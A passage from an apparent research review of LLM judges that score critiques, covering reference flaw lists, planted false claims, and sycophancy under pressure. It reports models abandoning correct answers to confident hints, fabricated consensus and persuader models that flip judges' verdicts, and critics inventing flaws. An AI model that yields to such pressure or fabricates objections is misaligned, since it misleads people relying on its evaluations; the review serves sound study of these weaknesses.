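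The two kinds of damage would affect a flaw list differently. Suppose the list for the mean function wrongly includes a crash on an empty list, and a critic claims the same crash. A judge that follows the list accepts an invented flaw. Rejecting the claim would be correct, although Lee, Hwang and colleagues would count that as an error because they instructed their judges to grade by the reference alone. But wrong entries about specific items will probably go unchallenged, because a judge has no firm prior knowledge of a particular program and little reason to doubt the entry unless it traces the code.

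A judge that, like GPT-4o, tends to require both sources to agree could also reject a correct description of a listed bug because it found no fault in the code. This error would be most likely with subtle bugs, which are the ones most worth planting.

If the document results carry over, a judge will treat a flaw's absence from the reference list as evidence that the flaw isn't real, even when the item being critiqued would confirm it. The judge will therefore reject more flaws, both real and invented. Warning it that the list is incomplete would then lead it to accept more of both.

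*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows this strictness in ordinary grading. A judge compared answers about Korean statutes with official answers and agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time, with a false-negative rate of 10.8%. Most of the wrong rejections occurred when the official answer was brief and the response gave more specific details. The judge treated the reference as complete and penalised correct details missing from it.

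An experimenter can measure both effects on critiques by editing the judge's list of seeded flaws. Deleting some of the flaws shows how much less often the judge accepts claims that describe them. Adding false entries shows whether the judge accepts invented flaws that match them. Comparing these results with a run that has no list would show how much of the judge's apparent skill comes from the list.

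### References that the judge writes itself

When no reference exists, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges that graded three other models' answers on 21 tasks. They asked whether a judge that can answer a question is also better at grading other answers to it.

When judges had no reference, answering a question correctly was only weakly correlated with grading an answer to it correctly, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right. Across the three main datasets, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. One reason is that the judges approved too many answers. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the share of answers they called correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points.

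When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. The higher correlation makes it easier to predict which judge will do well, but doesn't by itself make the judges more accurate. On MMLU Pro, a self-written reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. A judge whose own reference is wrong can reject a correct answer just because the two differ.

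For critiques, the equivalent is to have the judge list the item's flaws before it reads the critique. The list would include only flaws the judge can find, so it would omit a strong critic's best discoveries. It could also include invented flaws. Models often make the same mistakes, so the judge and the critic might both report a nonexistent crash on an empty list, and the judge's flaw list would then seem to confirm the critic's claim. None of these studies tested how often that happens.

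### Instructions for using the reference

How much a good reference helps a judge also depends on the prompt's instructions for using it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers on five datasets with human preferences. The table shows the models' average agreement with people.

| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
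|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 72.3% |
| Basic, with a reference added | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| Basic, with a reference added | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| Detailed criteria | None | 73.7% |
| Detailed criteria and instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the basic prompt raised accuracy by less than two points. The last prompt, which instructed the judge to check facts against the reference, work out what made the reference a good response, and compare each answer with it, did much better. The detailed criteria alone account for little of the improvement, because without a reference they brought accuracy to only 73.7%.

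Weaker judges improved the most. Llama-3-8B went from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5% with the full one, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.2% to 85.9%. References helped even when they did not come from the best models. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.3% without a reference, 85.0% with references from Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B.

Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to pick whichever answer was more similar to the reference. It averaged 77.7% across the 11 open models, but was less suitable for GPT-4o. On a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, GPT-4o scored:

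| GPT-4o's instructions | Its own references | References edited by people |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reference to assess the answers | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Pick the more similar answer | 84.2% | 85.9% |

With no reference it scored 85.4%, slightly better than when it matched answers to its own, sometimes flawed, references. These small differences make sense, because similarity to the reference is a good guide for a judge that is weaker than its reference, while a stronger judge does worse when it sets its own assessment aside.

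None of these prompts would work unchanged for judging critiques. The best one also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which is reasonable when one short answer is enough. If the reference were a list of flaws, the same instruction would lead the judge to penalise every real flaw that the list omits.

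## False claims that are caught alone and credited in context

A judge with no reference has to check each claim against the item. The most direct way to test whether it does is to plant false claims of error in critiques, ask the judge for scores, and count how many of the planted claims earn credit. No published study appears to have done exactly this. The closest experiments either ask models to look for false statements in reviews, which alerts them that some may be present, or measure how much a false statement influences a model doing another task.

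### False statements planted in peer reviews

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *HalluPeer*. They took human-written reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and had a model rewrite single sentences to misdescribe the paper, for example by changing a number or wrongly saying that a comparison was missing. Other models then used the paper to judge whether a sentence, or a whole review, contained a false statement.

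The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these approximate error rates:

| Model | Altered sentences missed | Original sentences flagged | Altered reviews missed | Original reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 16% | 11% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19% | 24% | 8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 19% | 39% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 26% | 78% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 11% | 3% | 15% | 4% |

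If GPT-5.2 credited every sentence it failed to flag, it would accept 27% of false claims. The judges of programming feedback typically accepted 75% or more, but they had not been told to look for false statements.

Whole reviews were much harder to judge. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of altered reviews but also 73% of original ones, while Llama flagged 22% of altered reviews and 8% of original ones. The two models were almost equally bad at telling altered reviews from originals. Length explains much of GPT-5.2's poor result. A model that wrongly flags 16% of sentences would, if its errors were independent, flag 83% of ten-sentence reviews that contain nothing false.

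These rates may be somewhat off for invented flaws because some of the altered sentences summarise or praise the paper instead of criticising it. A model may also have been right to accept some of the altered sentences. An automatic filter removed rewrites that meant the same as the original, but a rewrite can change the meaning and still be true.

The trained model also did less well on real mistakes than the table suggests. Annotators found 20 false statements in 1,161 unaltered reviews. A version trained only on altered reviews from the other conference caught all 20, but it also flagged about 250 (22%) of the reviews that contained none, so fewer than one in ten of its warnings were correct.

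*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used something closer to an invented flaw. GPT-4o turned strengths that human reviewers had listed into weaknesses, changing "the paper is clearly written" to "the paper is unclear", for example. Twenty-one models then assessed whether the weaknesses were present. The results are average errors on a numerical score, which don't convert into an acceptance rate. The average error was 1.46 for the smallest models and 1.41 for the largest, so size made little difference. On the matching test with false praise, seven models had the same average error, 2.99, which suggests that they gave nearly every paper the same score.

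*Counsel* has some of the data needed for the missing experiment, since it records which errors people thought a model should not have flagged. It leaves the automatic scoring of those critiques to future work.

### Impossible statistics from a plausible source

Pradhan and Goley compared how models treat the same false statement when it appears alone and when it appears among other sources. They tested three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

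Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease, and then gave its own estimate. The experiment varied how one source, the *focal source*, presented its figure. Depending on the version, this source gave only the number, described a sound method (without statistics, with valid statistics or with impossible ones), or used technical jargon that didn't suit the problem.

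An index measures how far the focal source pulled the model away from the other sources:

*influence = (model's estimate − mean of the others) / (focal source's estimate − mean of the others)*

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the focal source's figure. In one conversation, the other sources put retention at about 82%, while the focal source put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still settled on 52 to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

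When the focal source disagreed with all the others, it had much more influence if it described a sound method than if it gave only a number. Valid statistics increased its influence further, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing, because they deserve no more trust than no statistics. Unsuitable jargon had very little influence, so the models did respond to the kind of analysis described.

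The models treated the same claims very differently when asked to review them one at a time. The table compares the two situations for the Claude models. Another language model classified both the reviews and the reasoning.

| Model and topic | Named the specific fault when reviewing the claim alone | Questioned the statistic in the conversation | Still endorsed the source after questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
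| Opus 4.5, retention | 100% | 15.4% | 65% |
| Opus 4.5, advertising | 15% | 1.3% | 84% |
| Opus 4.5, disease | 96% | 1.7% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.5, retention | 100% | 29.4% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.5, advertising | 7% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.5, disease | 97% | 2.3% | 87% |
| Haiku 4.5, retention | 100% | 23.7% | 77% |
| Haiku 4.5, advertising | 0% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5, disease | 84% | 6.3% | 96% |

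Opus always found the retention fault on its own, but in the conversation it both questioned the interval and withheld its endorsement only about 5% of the time (35% of 15.4%).

The three topics differ in how well they show that models fail to use an ability they have. In the advertising example, the source reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to pick seven of the 14, so the test cannot produce a p-value below about 0.0003. Models seldom noticed this error even when they saw the claim alone, so missing it in context is weak evidence that they failed to use an ability they had.

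The disease example shows the sharpest drop. Its faulty statistic is a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible because measurement error should limit the correlation to about 0.75. But they also cite published values of up to 0.87, so it seems fairer to call 0.97 implausible.

The models did better on the retention example, which has the most obvious fault, than the 74% average suggests. A separate analysis estimates the focal source's share of the total influence of all four sources. For Opus, this share was 60% with a sound method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. The shares were 44%, 66% and 44% for Sonnet, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4. These three models gave the impossible interval almost no extra credit. In the other two topics, impossible statistics raised the share at least as much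 as valid ones for all six models. This measure is cruder than the influence index because it ignores how many of the other sources agree, but it suggests that models discount some blatant errors in context and credit subtler ones.

In the conversation, the model had more sources to read than in the review, and it also had to produce an estimate instead of a review. A judge's task is similar to the estimate when it must give a critique one overall score, and closer to the review when it checks claims one by one.

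### Doubting a claim without checking it

All six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a judge's doubt about an invented flaw doesn't prove that it found the error. Doubt in a judge's reasoning doesn't guarantee a lower score either, since judges endorsed some claims after questioning them.

More careful instructions helped less than hoped. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. Pradhan and Goley then gave them a checklist of the exact tests to apply, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow for the sample. A user could write such a checklist only if they already knew the faults. The table shows the focal source's influence with and without the checklist.

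| Model | Impossible statistics: without → with checklist | Valid statistics: without → with checklist | Difference between valid and impossible: without → with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
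| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

With the checklist, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted both the impossible and the valid statistics less, while Qwen and OLMo trusted both more. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produces blanket scepticism rather than discernment. That seems too harsh, because the difference between trust in valid and impossible statistics (last column) grew for every model. Like *a* − *f* for a judge of critiques, this difference determines how well the model separates good evidence from bad. The checklist improved that separation, though it also shifted the overall level of trust.

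*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) audited Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large as reviewers of papers with 145 planted errors. Without an instruction to verify, the two models caught only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify also helped here, roughly doubling the number caught, though some of that gain may come from more frequent objections rather than better checking.

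### Signals inside two of the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for a trace of the faulty statistics in the activations of Qwen and OLMo. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

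Probes that distinguished sound methods from unsuitable ones worked across topics, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. Probes meant to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo when the models read the whole conversation, but averaged 0.87 and 0.88 on claims presented alone. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models represent whether a statistic is valid when it appears alone but suppress that signal when they combine sources.

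The averages for isolated claims need some caution because a probe counts as successful even if it consistently ranks the examples backwards, as the probes trained on disease did when tested on retention. A probe trained on retention also separated valid from impossible advertising statistics, scoring 0.78 for Qwen and 1.00 for OLMo, although Qwen named the advertising fault in 1% of its reviews and OLMo in none. The probes may have detected a superficial difference, such as extra digits, rather than any recognition by the models that a number was impossible.

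In another test, Pradhan and Goley corrupted Qwen's representation of the focal source's message and then restored the clean activations one layer at a time. Valid and impossible statistics affected the estimate in nearly the same way at every layer. This experiment skipped Qwen's written reasoning, so it can't show what happens when the model reasons in writing first. They also acknowledge that a signal could persist in a form their probes miss.

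### When the judge can look at the record

Scoring a critique differs from this experiment in three ways. The judge usually reads one critique instead of four conflicting sources. It gives a score or a verdict on each claim instead of estimating a quantity that the sources dispute. It often also sees the item being critiqued, whereas the models in the conversation had no data to check the focal source against and could only notice that its numbers were inconsistent with its own description.

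Models can be much less likely to accept a false claim when they have access to the record. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, had eight models write rulings in 120 US Supreme Court cases. They planted a false procedural fact, most often about what the lower court had decided, in one lawyer's argument and left the correct version in the case record. The models could open and search the files. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false fact as true.

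This is the best evidence that current models can resist a planted falsehood without a specific warning. But the error was easy to look up, and a ruling also counted as avoiding the error if it never mentioned the fact. An invented flaw such as "the function crashes on an empty list" is similarly easy to check, because the early return is visible in the code. A false claim about how two parts of a long program interact would take much more work to check.

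The same models did worse when they had to weigh arguments. Xie and colleagues wrote three generic reviews that argued against the actual decision on a paper, and one detailed review that supported it. Acting as conference chairs who could also read the paper, the models sided with the three generic reviews in 48% of cases on average. The rate was 20% for Claude Opus 5 and 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of those decisions reflect the models' own view of the paper. Compared with each model's decisions from the paper alone, the generic reviews raised that rate by 17 percentage points on average, by 47 points for GLM-5.3 and not at all for Opus 5.

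Reminding the models of a chair's duties cut the average from 48% to 28%. The reminder also reduced their agreement with a well-argued majority from 99% to 91%. The checklist had a similar but larger effect on valid statistics.

When two detailed reviews opposed two generic ones, the models tended to favour the detailed pair, whichever position it took. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews hardly changed how often the models followed the majority. Earlier, *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that a model summarising reviews relied heavily on the overall ratings and often neglected the text. Newer models may pay more attention to the text, but that could make a detailed false claim more persuasive.

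### Checking inside someone else's account

Judges can also do real checking and still miss the error. The transcript analysis in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most detail on how this happens. In the paper's experiments, a *proposer* solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, with five pairings of debaters and judges. In some versions, the judge was given only the proposer's side.

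In one puzzle, the proposer claimed the answer consisted of four copies of the input grid, two of them flipped. Claude Opus 4.5, judging without a critic, compared rows of the proposed answer with the input and found they matched. It did not test the rule on the puzzle's third worked example, where the bottom-right quarter is not a copy of the input. With a critic, the judge went back to all the worked examples and rejected the answer.

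The researchers classified such errors by having Claude Opus read the transcripts and answer a fixed set of questions about each verdict. Claude looked for four behaviours: verification; frame inheritance, where the judge checked only within the proposer's account; shortcuts, where the judge repeated someone's claim as if that were a check; and rationalisation, where the judge built an argument for a wrong verdict.

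Frame inheritance accounted for nearly all the wrong approvals on puzzles. On programming problems, shortcuts accounted for 92 to 100% of wrong approvals by the two weaker judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B. Frame inheritance appeared in 9 to 51% of Qwen3.5-35B's wrong approvals on these problems, depending on the format. The reviewer found rationalisation in 67 to 100% of cases where judges wrongly rejected a correct solution.

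No person checked Claude's classifications, and the researchers added categories during the work without going back to earlier transcripts. The puzzle percentages also rest on only 10 to 33 wrong approvals for each pairing and format. The large contrasts are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

A critique can replace a weak judge's own checking instead of prompting it. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%. Qwen3-4B dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three stronger judges kept checking in most cases.

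Judges that check less can also reject true claims. For the input 0, one program printed 4 instead of the correct 1, and the critic identified this failure. gpt-oss-20B dismissed the objection with a table that listed a special case for 0, which the program did not have. Qwen3.5-35B made the opposite mistake with a correct program that both debaters had described correctly. It reported a bug in how the code used a negative index, although the line above prevented that situation.

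Critics invented objections to correct solutions in 0.8 to 1.7% of all puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7% of all programming debates. These percentages include debates about wrong solutions, where such an objection is impossible, so the table uses more informative denominators.

| Critic | Task | Share of correct solutions that drew an objection | Share of objections aimed at correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
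| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1.3% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 2.8% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 4.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 4.7% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 16.4% | 33% |

The last column probably undercounts false objections, since a critic can reject an incorrect program for a false reason.

The researchers think programs attract more invented objections because a false trace of code looks convincing to a reader who doesn't run it. In one case, a critic stepped through a correct program but skipped the line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

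The totals put a rough limit on how often the judges accepted the false objections. Gemini 3 Flash rejected no correct puzzle solutions in the full debates, so it dismissed the one false objection it received. Qwen3-4B received about 106 false objections to correct programs and wrongly rejected about 74 programs, so at most 70% of those objections could have led to a wrong rejection. For the other two programming judges, wrong rejections were about as common as false objections, so the totals are compatible with almost any acceptance rate.

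## Judges that give way to assertion and pressure

A judge may accept the false claim that the mean function crashes on an empty list because it never checked the code, or because it traced the code wrongly, perhaps missing the early return. It may also work out that the function returns 0 but accept the claim anyway because the critic sounds certain or seems to be an authority. Only this last case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what someone asserts, whatever the evidence.

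In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave six models 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident hint that the answer was some wrong number. The hints lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. On one problem, Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". When a model judges a critique, its output rarely shows this clearly why it gave way, so an experimenter has to find the cause another way.

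### An experiment to separate the causes

An experimenter could keep an invented flaw fixed and change only who asserts it (for example, a senior engineer, a student or an automated tool) or how confidently they assert it. A different acceptance rate would show that the speaker's identity or confidence affects the judge. It would not prove sycophancy, because a judge that never examines the code can only base its decision on the speaker.

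The experimenter would learn more by adding a test result to the prompt, in this case that `mean([])` returned 0. The judge then doesn't need to trace the code, so if it still accepts the claim more often when it comes from the senior engineer, it is probably yielding. If it stops accepting the claim, the experimenter can ask it what the function returns for an empty list, without showing it the critique. If it answers correctly, it could have checked the claim but apparently didn't, and if it answers incorrectly, it would probably have failed even if it had checked.

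The experiment needs true claims as well as false ones. Senior engineers are right more often than students, so a judge that trusts them more isn't necessarily making a mistake. The harm comes from accepting more false claims without a matching increase in true ones.

### Same content, different manner

Another part of *RAudit* comes close to this design, but the models it tests answer questions instead of judging answers. Five models answered questions about cause and effect that each contained a trap, such as a hidden common cause, and then received a critique of their reasoning. Chang and Geng kept the substance of the critique the same but made its opening either polite or authoritative.

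With the authoritative opening, the models abandoned 28.8% of right answers, up from 19.3%, and corrected 30.7% of wrong answers, up from 25.2%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 5.9 points to 1.9. GPT-4o hardly responded to tone, while GPT-3.5 abandoned more right answers without correcting more wrong ones.

On the mathematics problems, the authoritative critiques worked better than the polite ones. But in the published examples, the polite critic repeats the wrong hint, so the critiques differed in more than tone.

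*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how judges respond to answers that express different levels of confidence. The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions. The judges also had a reference answer. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
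|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Confident | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Uncertain | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | Confident | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | Uncertain | 91.8% | 23.8% |

Adding confident language to answers didn't make either judge more likely to accept them. The smaller judge gave answers much less credit when they expressed doubt, whether they were right or wrong, but doubt had much less effect on the larger judge. If current judges treat critiques the same way, a critic gains by leaving out its doubts but not by sounding more confident.

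Whether the claim comes from the person the model is talking to also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, one of which was the model's own. In one version, the opposing answer came as a user's reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and was asked to choose the more accurate one. The models sided with the opposing argument more often when it came as a user's reply. Detailed reasoning made a reply more persuasive even when the conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks persuaded more than formal critiques did. A judge that reads a critique as a document to assess is closer to the side-by-side version, in which the models gave way less.

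### Nine judges under challenge

The largest test of judges under pressure is *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta. Nine models judged, among other things, whether responses were safe, whether text was toxic and whether a machine had written it. Six datasets gave 14 judging tasks, half with two possible verdicts and half with a scale from 1 to 5. After recording each judge's first verdict, the researchers tried to change it in three ways:

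- They repeated the request, added a random string to the prompt, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. None of this gives the judge any new information.
- They challenged the verdict once, with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or an invented report that other reviewers disagreed.
- They kept up the challenge for ten turns, using either the same scripts or another model that read the conversation and wrote each new challenge to fit.

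A verdict on the 1-to-5 scale counted as changed only if it moved by two or more points. Trivial changes to the prompt altered 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The table shows the average results for the challenges.

| Challenge | Two-way verdicts, one turn | Two-way verdicts, ten turns | 1-to-5 scores, one turn | 1-to-5 scores, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
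| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Persuader model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures are higher than those in the table. Depending on the task, 25 to 71% of verdicts changed under scripted pushback and 62 to 91% changed with a persuader. The scripted range matches only the results for ten turns of invented consensus on two-way verdicts, and other scripted challenges changed as few as 2% of verdicts on some tasks. The persuader range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, while the table appears to count each persuader separately.

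Invented consensus was the most effective script, although it gives the judge no information about the item. The appeal to authority was barely more effective than a plain counterargument.

A single scripted challenge changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on average, about as many as the trivial changes did, but 32% of GPT-5's. Across all the types of pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models kept 79 to 81% of their verdicts, while the other six judges kept 42 to 70%. Those three were the only judges running with reasoning switched on. Grok-4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without it, so the results for the GPT and Claude judges may overstate how easily they give way when they can reason first.

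The researchers also chose items that judges were likely to find uncertain. On an unselected sample from one safety dataset, ten turns of scripted pressure changed 12 to 20% of two-way verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the selected items. The persuaders did equally well on both samples.

The nine judges changed their verdicts most often on items they had disagreed about from the start. The rank correlation between the size of the initial majority and the rate of change averaged about −0.59. Much of the yielding therefore happened where the judges had weak grounds for their verdicts, which makes it harder to tell whether a judge gave way without checking or tried to check and failed.

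### Most changes were for the worse

On the five datasets that have correct labels, 56 to 63% of changes under scripted pressure were *corrupting*, meaning that they moved the verdict away from the label, and the rest were *corrective*. With a persuader, 70% were corrupting.

The Meta researchers conclude that the judges' sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. Accuracy did fall, but the ratio alone doesn't support that explanation. A judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones to correct. If *q* is the share of first verdicts that were right, *c* the chance that a right verdict changes and *w* the chance that a wrong one does, then

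*corrupting share = qc / [qc + (1 − q)w]*

If judges changed their verdicts without regard to the truth, *c* and *w* would be equal and the corrupting share would be *q*. A judge that started with 80% accuracy and had a corrupting share of 60% would change its wrong verdicts 2.7 times as often as its right ones, so it would distinguish good objections from bad fairly well but still lose accuracy. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the same share would mean that the judge changed right verdicts 1.5 times as often as wrong ones.

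The chances *c* and *w* correspond roughly to the rates at which a judge accepts false and true claims. If a judge never yields, both are zero, so it accepts no false claims but also keeps every mistake. On one safety dataset with the 1-to-5 scale, 61% of the changes that followed a counterargument were corrections, which a judge that ignored all challenges would have missed.

### Agents that receive deceptive criticism

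Both rates can be calculated from an experiment by Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025). In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, they had a model answer a question, receive criticism from a second copy of itself, and answer again. They call the second copy a judge, but in this report's terms it is the critic. They told the answering model to assess the criticism carefully and revise only if necessary.

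Some critics objected to every answer, and others objected only to correct ones. They used a stock phrase with no reasons, an argument with invented evidence, or an argument backed by real passages from the web. The arguments with invented evidence used either a scholarly style, which could cite fabricated studies, or a conversational style.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, stock phrases alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.5% to 76.0%, and invented scholarly claims cut it to 54.6%. The stock phrases therefore caused about half as large a drop without offering any argument. GPT-4o could evidently answer most of the questions, so it most likely gave way to pressure, although a phrase like "Can you try again?" could also be read as an instruction to give a different answer.

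WinoGrande is especially useful here because its questions have only two options, so a model that abandons a wrong answer switches to the right one. The percentages of right answers abandoned are calculated from the drop in accuracy when the critic objected only to correct answers. The percentages of wrong answers corrected come from tests with the critic that objected to every answer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, scholarly critic | Wrong answers corrected, scholarly critic | Right answers abandoned, conversational critic | Wrong answers corrected, conversational critic |
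|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 66% | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52% | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 58% | 46% | 61% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 30% | 29% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 7% | 44% | 21% | 68% |

Qwen changed its answer about equally often whether it had been right or wrong, so criticism barely helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were much better at this, but they were wrong on only about a tenth of the questions, so their correction rates are based on few cases.

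Ming and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either style across models. On each of four question sets, GPT-4o lost more accuracy to the scholarly critic that objected to everything, while o4-mini lost more to the conversational one.

The drop in accuracy also depended on which model wrote the criticism. On ARC-Challenge, with criticism in the scholarly style, Qwen's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when the critic was another copy of Qwen, and to 60.4% when it was GPT-4.1. If the same holds for judges, they will accept more invented flaws from stronger critics, and using the same correction for judge error on every critic will overrate the stronger ones.

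Web evidence reduced accuracy the most, by more than half for most of the models. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. In one question about which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, the expected answer is plastic bottles. The critic argued for aluminium cans and cited a refinery whose petroleum coke is used in aluminium smelting. A model that accepts this argument has some evidence for its new answer, so the change is not clearly sycophantic.

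### When a different judge scores the revisions

To find out whether the apparent benefit of critique depends on the judge, Chang and Geng also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 score the same answers from before and after the critiques. Nobody put pressure on these judges.

The net effect of critique is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers lost. It was positive for four of the five models when GPT-4o judged and for only one when GPT-5.2 did. The reported net effects and ratios imply roughly these counts:

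| Model receiving the critique | Corrected and lost, GPT-4o judging | Net | Corrected and lost, GPT-5.2 judging | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 and 44 | +42 | 50 and 14 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 and 29 | +30 | 20 and 31 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 and 67 | +20 | 53 and 63 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 and 44 | +11 | 22 and 27 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 56 and 66 | −10 | 37 and 79 | −42 |

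Chang and Geng interpret this as a stronger judge exposing sycophancy that a weaker one had hidden. For Claude, at least, the two judges found almost the same number of right answers lost, 29 and 31, but the number of revisions credited as corrections fell from 59 with GPT-4o to 20 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 credited fewer corrections for every model, so GPT-4o may instead have been accepting revisions that were still wrong. The paper doesn't compare either judge's verdicts with human ones, so this remains a guess.

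The three small negative results under GPT-5.2 could also be due to chance. Chang and Geng describe 1,000 cases, but the GPT-4o counts match a subsample of 226, each answered after a polite critique and after an authoritative one. By GPT-5.2's scoring, critique clearly helped Llama, clearly harmed GPT-4o and had no clear effect on the other three.

### From a challenged verdict to a critique

A judge usually reads a critique once and then gives its score, which is closer to the one-turn results in *Jagged Judges* than to the ten-turn ones. But even in the one-turn results, the challenger disputes a verdict that the judge has already given, whereas a critic makes a claim about the item before the judge has said anything. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar distinction in earlier work, between a user who states a view in the first prompt and one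 who objects after the model has answered.

It isn't clear whether a judge is more likely to yield before or after it has given a verdict. With no earlier verdict to defend, it may accept a claim more readily, but it also isn't being told that it made a mistake. The wrong hints in the mathematics problems came before the model had answered, as a critique does, and they lowered accuracy by at most 9 points. But arithmetic is easier to check than many claims about code.

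The ten-turn results would be relevant if the critic could reply to the judge, or if a developer appealed against a score. A judge that lists an item's flaws before reading the critique also has an initial verdict that the critique can challenge. A judge that sees several critiques with the same mistake is in a similar position to one that is told of an invented consensus.

None of the 14 tasks in *Jagged Judges* involved reviewing code or checking mathematics. Judges gave way most when deciding whether a machine had written a text, a task that depends on stylistic clues and gives them no definite fact to check. They may give way less on claims about code when they can see the relevant lines.

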